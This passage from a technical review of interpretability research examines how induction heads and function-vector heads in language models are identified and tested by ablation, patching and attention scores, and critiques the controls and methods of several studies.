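The random baseline may also make induction heads look less useful than they are. Yin and Steinhardt describe it as randomly sampled heads and don't mention excluding FV heads. Randomly removing 20% of the heads in Pythia-6.9b would remove about four of its top 20 FV heads on average, while the induction ablation removes none. If the two ablations do equal damage, some of the random ablation's damage probably comes from losing FV heads, so the induction heads must be contributing something. A random baseline that spared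 the top 2% of FV heads would show how much they contribute.

### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and measured it on 10,000 texts from the Pile after removing the same heads. In models of 345 million parameters or more, the pattern was reversed, and removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind had about the same effect as removing random heads.

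The results don't contradict the finding of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads matter for in-context learning in small models, because the two studies used "in-context learning" to mean different abilities. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, which a model can predict by copying, but many few-shot tasks require a word that the prompt doesn't contain.

The token-loss difference can also miss heads that help throughout a text. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing one group of heads raised both losses by 0.3, the difference would still be 0.4. If removing another group raised only the later loss, by 0.1, the difference would fall to 0.3. The second group would seem more important, even though removing the first raised the loss more at both positions.

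In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) later repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models and found the same two-way pattern in each. They trained the models, all based on a 3-billion-parameter design, on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard model, one started with four layers and gained more by duplicating them during training, and one ran a block of layers twice.

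They also measured how much the loss rose at each position when they removed 9% of the heads. The rise from removing FV heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the rise from removing induction heads kept growing. In the standard model, removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text. A head can therefore have little effect on the token-loss difference and still matter for predicting ordinary text.

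In the two models with repeated or duplicated layers, induction heads eventually mattered more than FV heads for late tokens. Removing many induction heads also hurt few-shot performance more than in the standard model, so how much these heads matter depends partly on how the model was built and trained.

### Two functions and two methods of selection

Yin and Steinhardt chose induction heads by their attention on random text and FV heads by their causal effect on few-shot tasks. They then judged both groups by their effect on few-shot performance. This gave FV heads an advantage, because they had been selected for affecting the kind of prediction being tested, while an induction head could qualify by attending to the right token even if its output did nothing. The result might therefore reflect a difference between the two kinds of heads or between the two selection methods.

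To guard against circularity, the researchers calculated FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so the FV heads could not do well simply because they carried information about the tasks used to choose them. But eleven of the 19 came from a random split of one collection, which includes translation from English into French, German and Spanish, so closely related tasks could easily fall on both sides of the split. Another four were variations on tasks from the same collection. The remaining four, which required the model to connect items in a description, provide a more independent test, although all the tasks shared a layout of ten examples followed by an input.

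Exclusion deals with a different problem. It prevents the induction group from including the strongest FV heads, but doesn't change how the researchers chose either group. A balanced comparison would choose heads for each function by both methods:

| Function | Chosen by attention | Chosen by causal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying tokens | Prefix matching on random repeats (used) | Token copying score |
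| Carrying the task | Attention to the answers in few-shot prompts | FV score (used) |

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top left of the table with the bottom right, so both the heads' function and the method of selecting them changed. If removing heads with high token copying scores also left few-shot accuracy intact, the difference would probably be due to function. If removing heads that attend to the answers reduced accuracy much less than removing heads with high FV scores, the selection method would matter too.

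Two existing results help. The first is that removing the induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing the FV heads did. If choosing by attention had mostly produced heads that do nothing, removing them should not have affected any measure, so the induction heads were doing something. This argument is weaker for the largest models, where the gap between the two effects was smaller.

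The second comes from the ablations by Feucht and colleagues, who chose token copiers by causal effect. Removing these heads largely spared translation, synonyms and antonyms in Llama-2-7b but not in Pythia-6.9b, so copying probably matters less for such tasks in Llama-2-7b. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads chosen by attention mattered little for few-shot accuracy in a version of Pythia-6.9b, so the method of choosing heads may have affected the result in this model. The two studies also used different prompts (matching lists in one, separate examples in the other), so settling this would require testing both rankings on the same tasks.

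### How FV heads develop

In all seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until the end of training. Many of the heads that ended training as FV heads had high prefix-matching scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. The heads that ended as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

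Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. They favour the first, in which induction is a simple mechanism that some heads learn early and then replace with the more effective FV mechanism. In the second, these heads keep the induction mechanism and add others, so their attention becomes more varied and their prefix-matching scores fall. They object to the second explanation because removing FV heads with low prefix-matching scores still does serious damage, which would be surprising if the heads needed both mechanisms. But the first explanation doesn't account for FV heads that never had high prefix-matching scores.

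The GPT-J results suggest another way to test these explanations. A falling prefix-matching score shows only that a head has changed how it attends in random text. The head may still attend like an induction head on few-shot prompts. Measuring attention on both kinds of text at each stage of training would show whether the heads lost this pattern or began to show it in fewer contexts.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads did, so something other than mature FV heads must have supported the early improvement. Induction heads are an obvious candidate. Repeating the ablations on a checkpoint from around step 5,000 would test whether induction heads mattered for few-shot tasks before FV heads existed. Ablations on the final models can't show this, because FV heads may have taken over that role by then.

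### Induction over roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied heads that seem to perform induction on the roles of tokens instead of the tokens themselves. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern such as ABA, made from random words, followed by an incomplete third. After "lamp tree lamp" and another example of the same kind, the model should complete "cup blue" with "cup". The model was right 95% of the time. The examples share no words, so prefix matching on the words can't find the answer.

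To find the heads that carry the rule, Yang and colleagues patched outputs between prompts that followed different rules but had the same answer. Here is a shortened version with one example in each prompt:

| Prompt | Example | Incomplete pattern | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABA | lamp tree lamp | cup blue | cup |
| ABB | tree lamp lamp | blue cup | cup |

They took a head's output at the end of the second prompt and patched it into the end of the first. A head that carried the word "cup" would not change the prediction, because "cup" was already the right answer. A head that carried the instruction to repeat the second item would shift the prediction towards "blue". They call heads with this effect symbolic induction heads.

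Across all the model's heads, this causal score had a correlation of 0.13 with prefix matching on random repeats and 0.82 with the FV score. Yang and colleagues conclude that separate sets of heads perform ordinary and symbolic induction, and that symbolic induction heads are essentially FV heads. The correlations support this in general, but they can't show how many heads rank near the top for both kinds of induction, a number Yang and colleagues don't report.

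Some of the gap between 0.82 and 0.13 could come from differences in measurement. The symbolic induction score and the FV score both come from patching heads at the last position on the same ABA and ABB tasks, while prefix matching measures attention on a different kind of text. On the rule prompts, the symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the last word of each earlier example, which is where an induction head working on roles should attend. An attention score based on those prompts might have agreed with the causal score much better.

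In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) tested the link to function vectors in Gemma 2-2B, a much smaller model, by adding a function vector for each rule to prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. When Wessel also zero-ablated seven symbolic induction heads, accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA. The vector could therefore replace those heads completely on ABB but only partly on ABA.

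This is better evidence of a shared function than a correlation would be, but Wessel built the vector from 29 heads and multiplied it by 25 before adding it, so it was not simply the natural output of the seven heads. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its length.

### Heads that suppress the right answer

Causal scores depend on the test prompts as well. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) examined three Pythia models on two tasks in which the examples follow a hidden rule about pairs of numbers. Among the heads that responded to the examples, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

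Some of these roles changed with the task. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that suppressed the right answer on one of the number tasks supported it on antonyms and suppressed it again on capital cities. A head that strongly helps on some tasks and strongly hinders others could therefore have an FV score close to zero when averaged over 26 tasks. Reporting scores for each task separately would reveal such heads.

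A group of heads can also look unimportant because its members cancel each other out. On one task in Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25 (measured in log-probability), and removing the suppressing heads strengthened it by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect. Similar cancellation could explain why removing induction heads had little effect in the larger models Yin and Steinhardt tested. Removing those heads one at a time, or in smaller groups, would show whether they contribute little or partly cancel each other out.

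## What happens when the heads with the highest attention scores are removed

Researchers often combine the two kinds of measure by ranking a model's heads on attention score, removing the top ones and checking whether the model gets worse. This takes far fewer runs than patching every head, but it tests the top heads only as a group. A large drop in performance shows that some of the removed heads matter but not which ones, and a small drop can have several causes.

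### Pattern tasks in two models

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova used this procedure on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025. They averaged each head's prefix-matching score over five strings, each made of 50 random tokens repeated four times. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

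They then mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3% of heads, which is about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. If the layers weren't matched, a drop in performance could simply mean that the high-scoring heads were in layers where losing any head is harmful.

In one task, the examples were four-letter sequences. Those that repeated a pair of letters, such as X H X H, had the label "Foo", and those with no pattern had the label "Bar". The model had to label a new sequence. In another task, "Foo" went with a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" with a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The labels mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to learn them from the examples. These are the accuracies with ten examples, where guessing would give about 50%:

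| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

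The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 32% from a "minimal" ablation, comes from the fall from 91.3% to 59.7%, which is 31.6 percentage points. Removing the top 3% of heads caused a loss of up to 39.8 points.

The same heads can seem more or less important depending on the prompt. On the word pairs, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with ten examples in the prompt and by 11 points with five. The intact model's accuracy with five examples was 83.1%. With ten examples, the model may have had enough evidence for the right label to answer correctly even after losing some of it.

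Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples in the prompt improved performance compared with none. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On a sentiment task the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with the examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, however, removing the top 1% did not reduce the benefit considerably more than removing random heads.

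Ranking by attention therefore found heads that usually mattered much more than others in the same layers. But Crosbie and Shutova warn that the prefix-matching score is only a proxy, and that confirming that a head is a true induction head would require examining its mechanism. Their caution was sensible, since Yin and Steinhardt later found that removing high-scoring heads while keeping the FV heads did little harm to few-shot accuracy in larger models.

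### Blocking attention without removing the head

Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether these heads matter because of where they attend. They left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to earlier tokens that had followed a token similar to the current one. In the letter tasks, they blocked attention to labels, newlines and colons.

Blocking this attention in the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced accuracy on the repeated letters to 65.3%, most of the way to the 59.7% that resulted from removing the heads. This suggests that most of these heads' contribution to the task depends on the kind of attention that the score measures. The result supports attention scores more directly than an ablation does, because blocking changes the attention itself.

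In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more harm than removal. With the top 3% of heads, accuracy on the same task was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. One likely reason is that attention weights must add up to one, so the blocked attention moves to other tokens. The head may then write misleading information, whereas removal by mean-ablation makes it write the same average output for every prompt. Blocking an equal number of other tokens in the same heads would show how much of the damage comes from moving attention rather than from losing the induction pattern.

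### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues removed up to 300 high-scoring heads from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested copying more directly. In their first test, they gave the model 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed it in the list, averaged over 5,000 random orders.

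After Bajaj and colleagues removed the 100 highest-scoring heads from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of copying was 0.02%, compared with 0.59% after they removed 100 random heads. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the figures were 1.4% and 6.9%. Removing more random heads from Mistral increased copying, from 4.4% with one head removed to 6.9% with 100. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some low-scoring heads normally reduce copying.

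The base version of Llama-3.1-8B hardly copied on this test. With all its heads intact, it gave the right word a probability of 0.10%, below the 0.20% expected from a random choice among the 500 words. Removing the top 100 heads lowered this to 0.09%, and removal had just as little effect on the instruction-tuned version. These results alone would suggest that Llama's high-scoring heads don't contribute to copying.

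The second test gave a very different result. The prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, with a copy after each of the first nine, and the model had to copy the tenth. Bajaj and colleagues measured how often the model followed a letter it had produced with the next letter in the list. The instruction-tuned Llama did this 98% of the time when intact, 28% with the top 50 heads removed, and 90% with 50 random heads removed. The same ranking had picked out heads that were very important when the model had to copy.

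The comparison with random heads stops being informative when too many heads are removed. With 100 heads removed, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 12% without its top heads and 21% without random ones, so removing almost any 100 heads broke it. The instruction-tuned Qwen did worse without 100 random heads (0%) than without its top 100 (25%). In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads already did slightly more harm than removing the top 25. An informative ablation removes enough heads to have an effect, but few enough that the model still works when random heads are removed instead.

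The first test's results for more than 100 removed heads also need checking. For the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the published probability is the same to five decimal places after removing 150 random heads as after removing 250, and the same after removing 200 as after removing 300. Removing another hundred heads should change the probability at least slightly.

### Why a top-five list can miss most of the mechanism

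Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested the effect of removing very few heads. The test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Wang calculated the gain from repetition as the average loss on the original tokens minus the average loss on the copy. For GPT-2 Small, these losses were 12.61 and 0.21, so the gain was 12.40.

Wang then mean-ablated the five heads that attended most strongly to the token about to be copied. In GPT-2 Small the losses became 12.51 and 7.65. The gain fell to 4.86, which means that the ablation destroyed 60.8% of it. The results varied widely between models:

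| Model | Heads in the model | Gain destroyed by removing the top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% |

Removing the five heads with the highest attention scores never eliminated all of the gain. The largest loss was in GPT-Neo, but Wang treats it as a caveat rather than evidence, because removing 32 random heads from that model also eliminated at least 63.5% of the gain.

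The low figures in GPT-2 Medium and Large may be partly because five heads are a smaller share of a larger model. But in Pythia-2.8B the top five are only 0.5% of the heads, and removing them still eliminated 41.3% of the gain. The right number of heads to list therefore depends on how contributions to the gain are distributed across each model's heads.

Wang grouped heads using only the model's weights to find those that a short list misses. He linked two heads if the directions one wrote to the running state lined up unusually well with the directions the other read. In GPT-2 Small, one group of 30 heads contained all of the top five. Removing the whole group destroyed 94.7% of the gain, while removing random heads, matched for number and layer, typically destroyed 1.9%. Removing only the other 25 heads in the group still destroyed 72.9%.

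Removing only head 4.11, a previous-token head among the 25, destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing the other 24 destroyed 13.5%, which is within the range of the random controls. Removing all 25 destroyed far more than the sum of these figures, probably because several heads can supply the induction heads with information about the previous token, so the model keeps most of the gain until most of those heads are removed. A next-token matching score wouldn't identify these previous-token heads.

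In GPT-2 Medium, the output of the top five heads was useful, but removing them had little effect while the other 42 heads in their group were present. Removing the top five from the intact model raised the loss on the second copy by 0.42. When Wang had already removed the other 42, removing the top five as well raised it by a further 2.22.

This can happen without any head changing its behaviour to compensate. Suppose five heads each add 4 to the logit of the right token, and 50,000 other tokens have logits of zero:

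| Heads removed | Logit of the right token | Probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 16 | 99.4% |
| 2 | 12 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.6% |

All five heads contribute equally, but removing one makes it look unimportant, and removing three makes those three look responsible for nearly everything. Some models also have backup heads, which contribute more after other heads are removed. Comparing the remaining heads' outputs before and after an ablation would distinguish backup heads from heads that were contributing all along.

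Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, found a similar threshold in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed one to ten of the top-scoring heads and tested the model on letter and word tasks based on those of Crosbie and Shutova. Removing one head did very little, but removing three or more lowered the model's accuracy on patterned letter sequences by about 75 percentage points.

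That drop probably overstates how much pattern recognition the model lost. On the letter tasks, removing three heads made the model better at labelling sequences without a pattern, which suggests that it had partly shifted towards labelling everything as having no pattern. Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs as they removed more heads. They counted an answer as correct only if the model's next token was the right label, whereas Crosbie and Shutova compared the probabilities of the possible labels and ignored all other tokens. Qwen2.5-7B declined more smoothly on the same tasks, so the threshold isn't the same in every model.

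A short top-k list can therefore omit most of the mechanism even when every head on it is correct. Wang's results don't show how long a list based on attention would have to be, because the groups of heads were chosen using the weights. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 heads by attention on the same test, with random controls at each step, would show how many are needed.

### Models trained on copying snippets

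If a higher induction score meant that a model relied more on its induction heads, training that raised the scores should also make ablation more harmful. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training models of 0.13 billion, 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters with and without added copying snippets. A forward-copy snippet repeats 20 random tokens in the same order, a second version repeats them in reverse, and a third mixes the two. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size had the same computing budget, so the snippets displaced some ordinary text.

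The snippets had mixed effects on the scores. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in the ordinary model. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model was the first to show clear induction heads, and its early peaks were higher.

The highest scores were close to 1 in the models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters but well below 0.5 in those with 1 billion, so no head in the largest models would have counted as an induction head under a cut-off of 0.5. Yet removing the top-scoring heads did more damage to the ordinary 1-billion model than to the ordinary 0.5-billion one. Sabry and Belz suggest, without testing either idea, that the larger model spreads copying over more heads, because it has 24 per layer instead of 16, or that it relies more on its MLP layers.

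Each ablation set the chosen heads' outputs to zero. Accuracy was then measured on 19 few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues, with ten examples each. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy relative to the intact model, with the change from removing random heads in brackets.

| Training | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
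| With forward-copy snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing the heads with the highest attention scores hurt the ordinary model most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training makes a model depend on a few induction heads, while training with the snippets spreads copying over a larger, more redundant set.

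The random controls weaken this conclusion. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing the top heads left the ordinary model 10.4 points below its random control and the forward-copy model 14.1 points below its own, so by this measure the forward-copy model depended more on its top heads. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model still depended more on its top heads, with a gap of 15.5 points compared with 11.9 for the forward-copy model.

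The 17% rise in the smallest ordinary model is harder to explain. Sabry and Belz attribute occasional small gains from random removal to noise or a regularising effect, but this gain is larger than most of the drops in the table. They also found that shuffling the answers among the examples didn't make the 0.13-billion-parameter models worse. Those models apparently weren't learning the tasks from the input-answer pairs, so it isn't clear what they lost when accuracy fell by 22.6%.

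The paper describes the removed heads as the top 2% in each layer, but 2% of 24 heads is less than one, so the number was rounded up to one head per layer. In the 1-billion models, this meant removing 30 heads, including the top head in layers that may have had no induction heads. By the paper's own count, only 12 of the 30 had a positive induction score in the ordinary model, and only 6 in the forward-copy model. The forward-copy model may have lost less accuracy simply because it lost fewer induction heads.

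Removing heads in order of score across the whole model would test redundancy better. If copying is more redundant in the forward-copy model, its accuracy should fall only after a larger number of induction heads have been removed.

The finding that higher scores need not improve performance is on firmer ground. The snippets made little difference on standard benchmarks, and the ordinary 1-billion model was the best of its size on the few-shot tasks. It was also better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 14.1 against 14.9 for the models trained with snippets. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

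### Training texts that build induction heads

Another way to intervene is to change the texts that build induction heads during training. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how much each training text affects a particular head. For a training text $z$ and a head with weights $\theta_h$, the estimate is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

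where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the text, $f$ is a measure of what the head does, and $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The estimate is large when learning from the text would move the head's weights in a direction that strongly affects $f$.

The choice of $f$ matters because attention scores capture only part of what a head does. If $f$ is a matching score based on raw attention weights, changing the head's value-output weights doesn't change $f$, so the gradient for those weights is zero. This makes $f$ poorly suited to finding the texts that teach a head what to write. A measure based on the head's effect on the prediction would cover both where the head attends and what it writes.

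To check their estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads form. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed the rise in prefix-matching scores, and repeating those texts sped it up. Leaving out or repeating random texts had little effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or repeated meaningless strings.

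In-context learning, measured as the fall in loss between early and late tokens, improved or worsened along with the scores. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that hidden common causes are possible. Other parts of the model could, for example, also learn to use repetition from repetitive text. The experiment shows that the texts affect both the heads and in-context learning, but not that they affect in-context learning only through the heads.

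Chen and colleagues measured loss on late tokens, so their results don't necessarily conflict with Sabry and Belz's finding that copying snippets didn't improve few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations had already shown that the heads that matter most for late-token loss can matter little for few-shot accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also found a possible reason why a model ends up with more induction heads than it needs for an easy copying task. The same texts may push several heads towards induction at once. In the 14-million-parameter model, the texts that most influenced one induction head largely overlapped with those that influenced the others, and they affected other induction heads about ten times as much as heads of other kinds.

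### Why a high-scoring head may have little effect

When removing a high-scoring head does little harm, there are three likely reasons. The head may write little that affects the prediction, other heads may do the same work, or the task may not require copying. A single ablation can't distinguish between them, but adding other tests can:

| Reason | Patching the head into a corrupted copying prompt | Removing it with similar heads on a copying test | Removing it with similar heads on the task |
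| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The head writes little | Little effect | The head adds little to the damage | The head adds little to the damage |
| Other heads do the same work | Copying improves | Copying fails | The task suffers |
| The task doesn't need copying | Copying improves | Copying fails | Little effect |

GPT-2 Medium fits the second row. Wang's test required copying, and the top five heads had a larger effect once the other heads in their group were removed. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is closer to the third row. Removing its top heads made no difference when a single word was repeated, because the model wasn't copying in that case, but it ruined the model's ability to copy a list.

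More than one reason can apply to the same head. If a few-shot task needs only a little copying and several heads can supply it, removing any one of them will have almost no effect. The effects of helpful and suppressing heads in a group can also cancel out, as they did in Pythia-410M.

It is harder to tell how many high-scoring heads write little, because these studies mostly removed heads in groups, and a group can have a large effect even if several of its heads write little. Patching each of the top heads separately would identify them with a small fraction of the compute needed to patch every head.

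## Errors that ablation can introduce, shown in GPT-2 small

A causal ranking can have its own errors, and even a correct one may miss the heads that a researcher wants to find. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives examples of both problems in GPT-2 Small. Juli Huang of Stanford University removed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and ranked them by how much worse the model became at copying. A coding error changed the ranking completely, and the corrected ranking had none of the model's best-known induction heads in its top five.

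### A four-word copying task

Each prompt contains four random single-token words, a full stop and the first three words again. For example, after "lamp tree cup blue. lamp tree cup", the model should predict "blue".

Huang made 200 prompts and used half of them, the discovery set, to rank the heads. Because a head can rank first partly by luck, Huang then checked the leading heads on the other half, the held-out set. A head's score was the average fall in the log-probability of the right word when Huang set the head's output to zero. Log-probability is measured here in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a fall of 0.41 nats cuts the probability to about 66% of what it was.

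For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the top five but excluded the top five. Causal scores take little compute in a model this small, and the whole experiment took under four minutes on an ordinary processor.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each head computes its weighted average as a list of 64 numbers. The attention block joins the lists from the layer's twelve heads into one list of 768 and multiplies it by the output projection to produce 768 new numbers.

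The attention block's output projection mixes the heads together, so every number in the block's output includes contributions from all twelve. Setting a group of 64 of these numbers to zero to remove one head therefore removes part of every head's contribution.

Here is an invented block with two heads, A and B, that returns only two numbers:

| | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
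| Contribution of head A | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution of head B | 2 | −1 |
| Output of the block | 5 | 2 |
| Output with head A removed correctly | 2 | −1 |
| Output with the first number set to zero | 0 | 2 |

Setting the first number to zero removes part of head B's contribution and leaves half of head A's in place. The correct method is to set the head's own numbers to zero *before* the output projection, which removes only that head's contribution to both numbers.

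Huang compared the two methods on the discovery set. The scores had a correlation of 0.057, which is indistinguishable from zero with 144 heads, and the two top fives had no head in common. The correlation is better evidence than the lack of overlap, because two unrelated rankings would have no overlap in their top fives about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again had no head in common.

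The error is easy to miss because the faulty code still runs, changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking. Huang found it in an existing program but did not survey others, so it isn't clear how many published rankings it affects. Huang's own code has automatic tests to confirm that the ablation changes only the chosen head's input to the output projection.

### Why accuracy can hide an effect

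GPT-2 Small predicted the right word on 99.5% of the copying prompts, but the average log-probability of that word was only −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. The right word came first because the remaining probability was spread over many other tokens.

Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 44% to 29%, while the most likely alternative stays at 10%. The model still predicts the right word, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the word's log-probability falls by 0.42. When accuracy is near 100%, removing a head lowers it only if the damage is large enough to put another token first.

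Accuracy has little room to fall when it is already near 0%. Huang also tested the model on sums such as "7+5=", and it got none right. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44, a probability of about 0.06%. If an ablation halved that probability, accuracy would stay at zero, but the log-probability would fall by 0.69.

### Huang's five heads and the induction heads

With the correct method, Huang's top five heads were 0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0 and 0.10 (layer first). Ranking heads by attention scores gives very different results in the same model. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured attention on repeated random tokens. Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 and 7.2 had the five highest induction scores, between 0.85 and 0.94. None of Huang's five heads was in the top ten by induction score.

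Other studies suggest what some of Huang's heads do:

- **0.10:** Wang and colleagues called this a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head, because it attended to a name's earlier occurrence but also to the tokens in between. It didn't stand out on repeated random tokens. In ordinary web text it attended strongly to the current token, and to the earlier occurrence if the token was a repeated name. Yamagiwa and colleagues took it off their list of duplicate-token heads because of its low score on random tokens.
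- **0.7:** Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, describe this as a head that always attends to the previous token. That can't hold for every text, since it isn't among the ten heads with the highest previous-token scores in Yamagiwa and colleagues' test, where the tenth scored only 0.33.
- **1.3:** Adler and colleagues found that this head attends to the start of the text and carries information about position.

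Heads 0.0 and 11.0 have no such label in these studies.

Huang's ranking can be valid even though it leaves out the induction heads, because it measures each head's *total* effect. This includes the head's direct effect on the logits and the effects of changing the input to later layers. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) explains that setting one head's output to zero changes the queries, keys and values in all later layers. There are 132 heads after layer 0, 72 after layer 5, and none after layer 11.

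If an early head helps four induction heads find their target, removing it weakens all four, while removing one induction head leaves the other three working. The early head can therefore rank higher than any of them even though it copies nothing. Heads in layer 0 also feed the first MLP block, which is unusually important in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues found that removing this block made the model favour the wrong name in their sentences with two names, whereas removing any other single MLP block made little difference.

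But being early isn't enough to give a head a large effect. Huang's layer-matched sets came mostly from layers 0 and 1, and their heads had an average effect of only 0.051 nats, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn from the whole model. The top early heads must be doing something that most other early heads don't. Head 11.0 also needs a different explanation, because no heads come after it.

The induction heads may rank low because they can substitute for one another. Wang's ablations in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* showed that, as a group, they matter for copying.

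The heads aren't all interchangeable, however. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that head 5.1 specialises in matching several preceding tokens, while 5.5 mostly matches one. Huang's prompts repeat three words before the answer, so both kinds of match are possible, and one head might compensate when the other is ablated. A prompt that repeated only one word would be a better test of 5.5 alone.

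### A stable ranking with weak specificity

Huang's ranking was very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the discovery and held-out scores over all 144 heads. On the held-out prompts, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head. None of the 1,000 random sets matched the top five, nor did any of the layer-matched sets. This gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws.

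The p-value adds little to the correlation, because when a ranking barely changes between the two halves of the prompts, its top five heads will almost certainly beat random sets of heads on the second half too. Together, the results rule out luck in the choice of prompts, but not errors that affect both halves equally, such as a side effect of setting outputs to zero.

To test whether the heads matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on the sums from their effect on the copying task. The difference was 0.139 nats for the top five and 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). This means that removing one of the top five also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to a sum by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of its effect on copying. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. The difference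 shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

The top five heads in GPT-2 Small therefore seem to be generally useful, at least in part. In DistilGPT2, however, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so its top heads were much more specific to copying.

Sums are a questionable control for a model that can't do them. A fall in the log-probability of "12" after "7+5=" may only mean that the model has become less likely to write any number. A task the model can do without copying, such as completing well-known phrases, would be easier to interpret. Huang's random controls required every head's effect on both tasks, so the same data could also be used to rank the heads by the difference between the two effects. This might bring the induction heads closer to the top.

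### Outputs the model never saw in training

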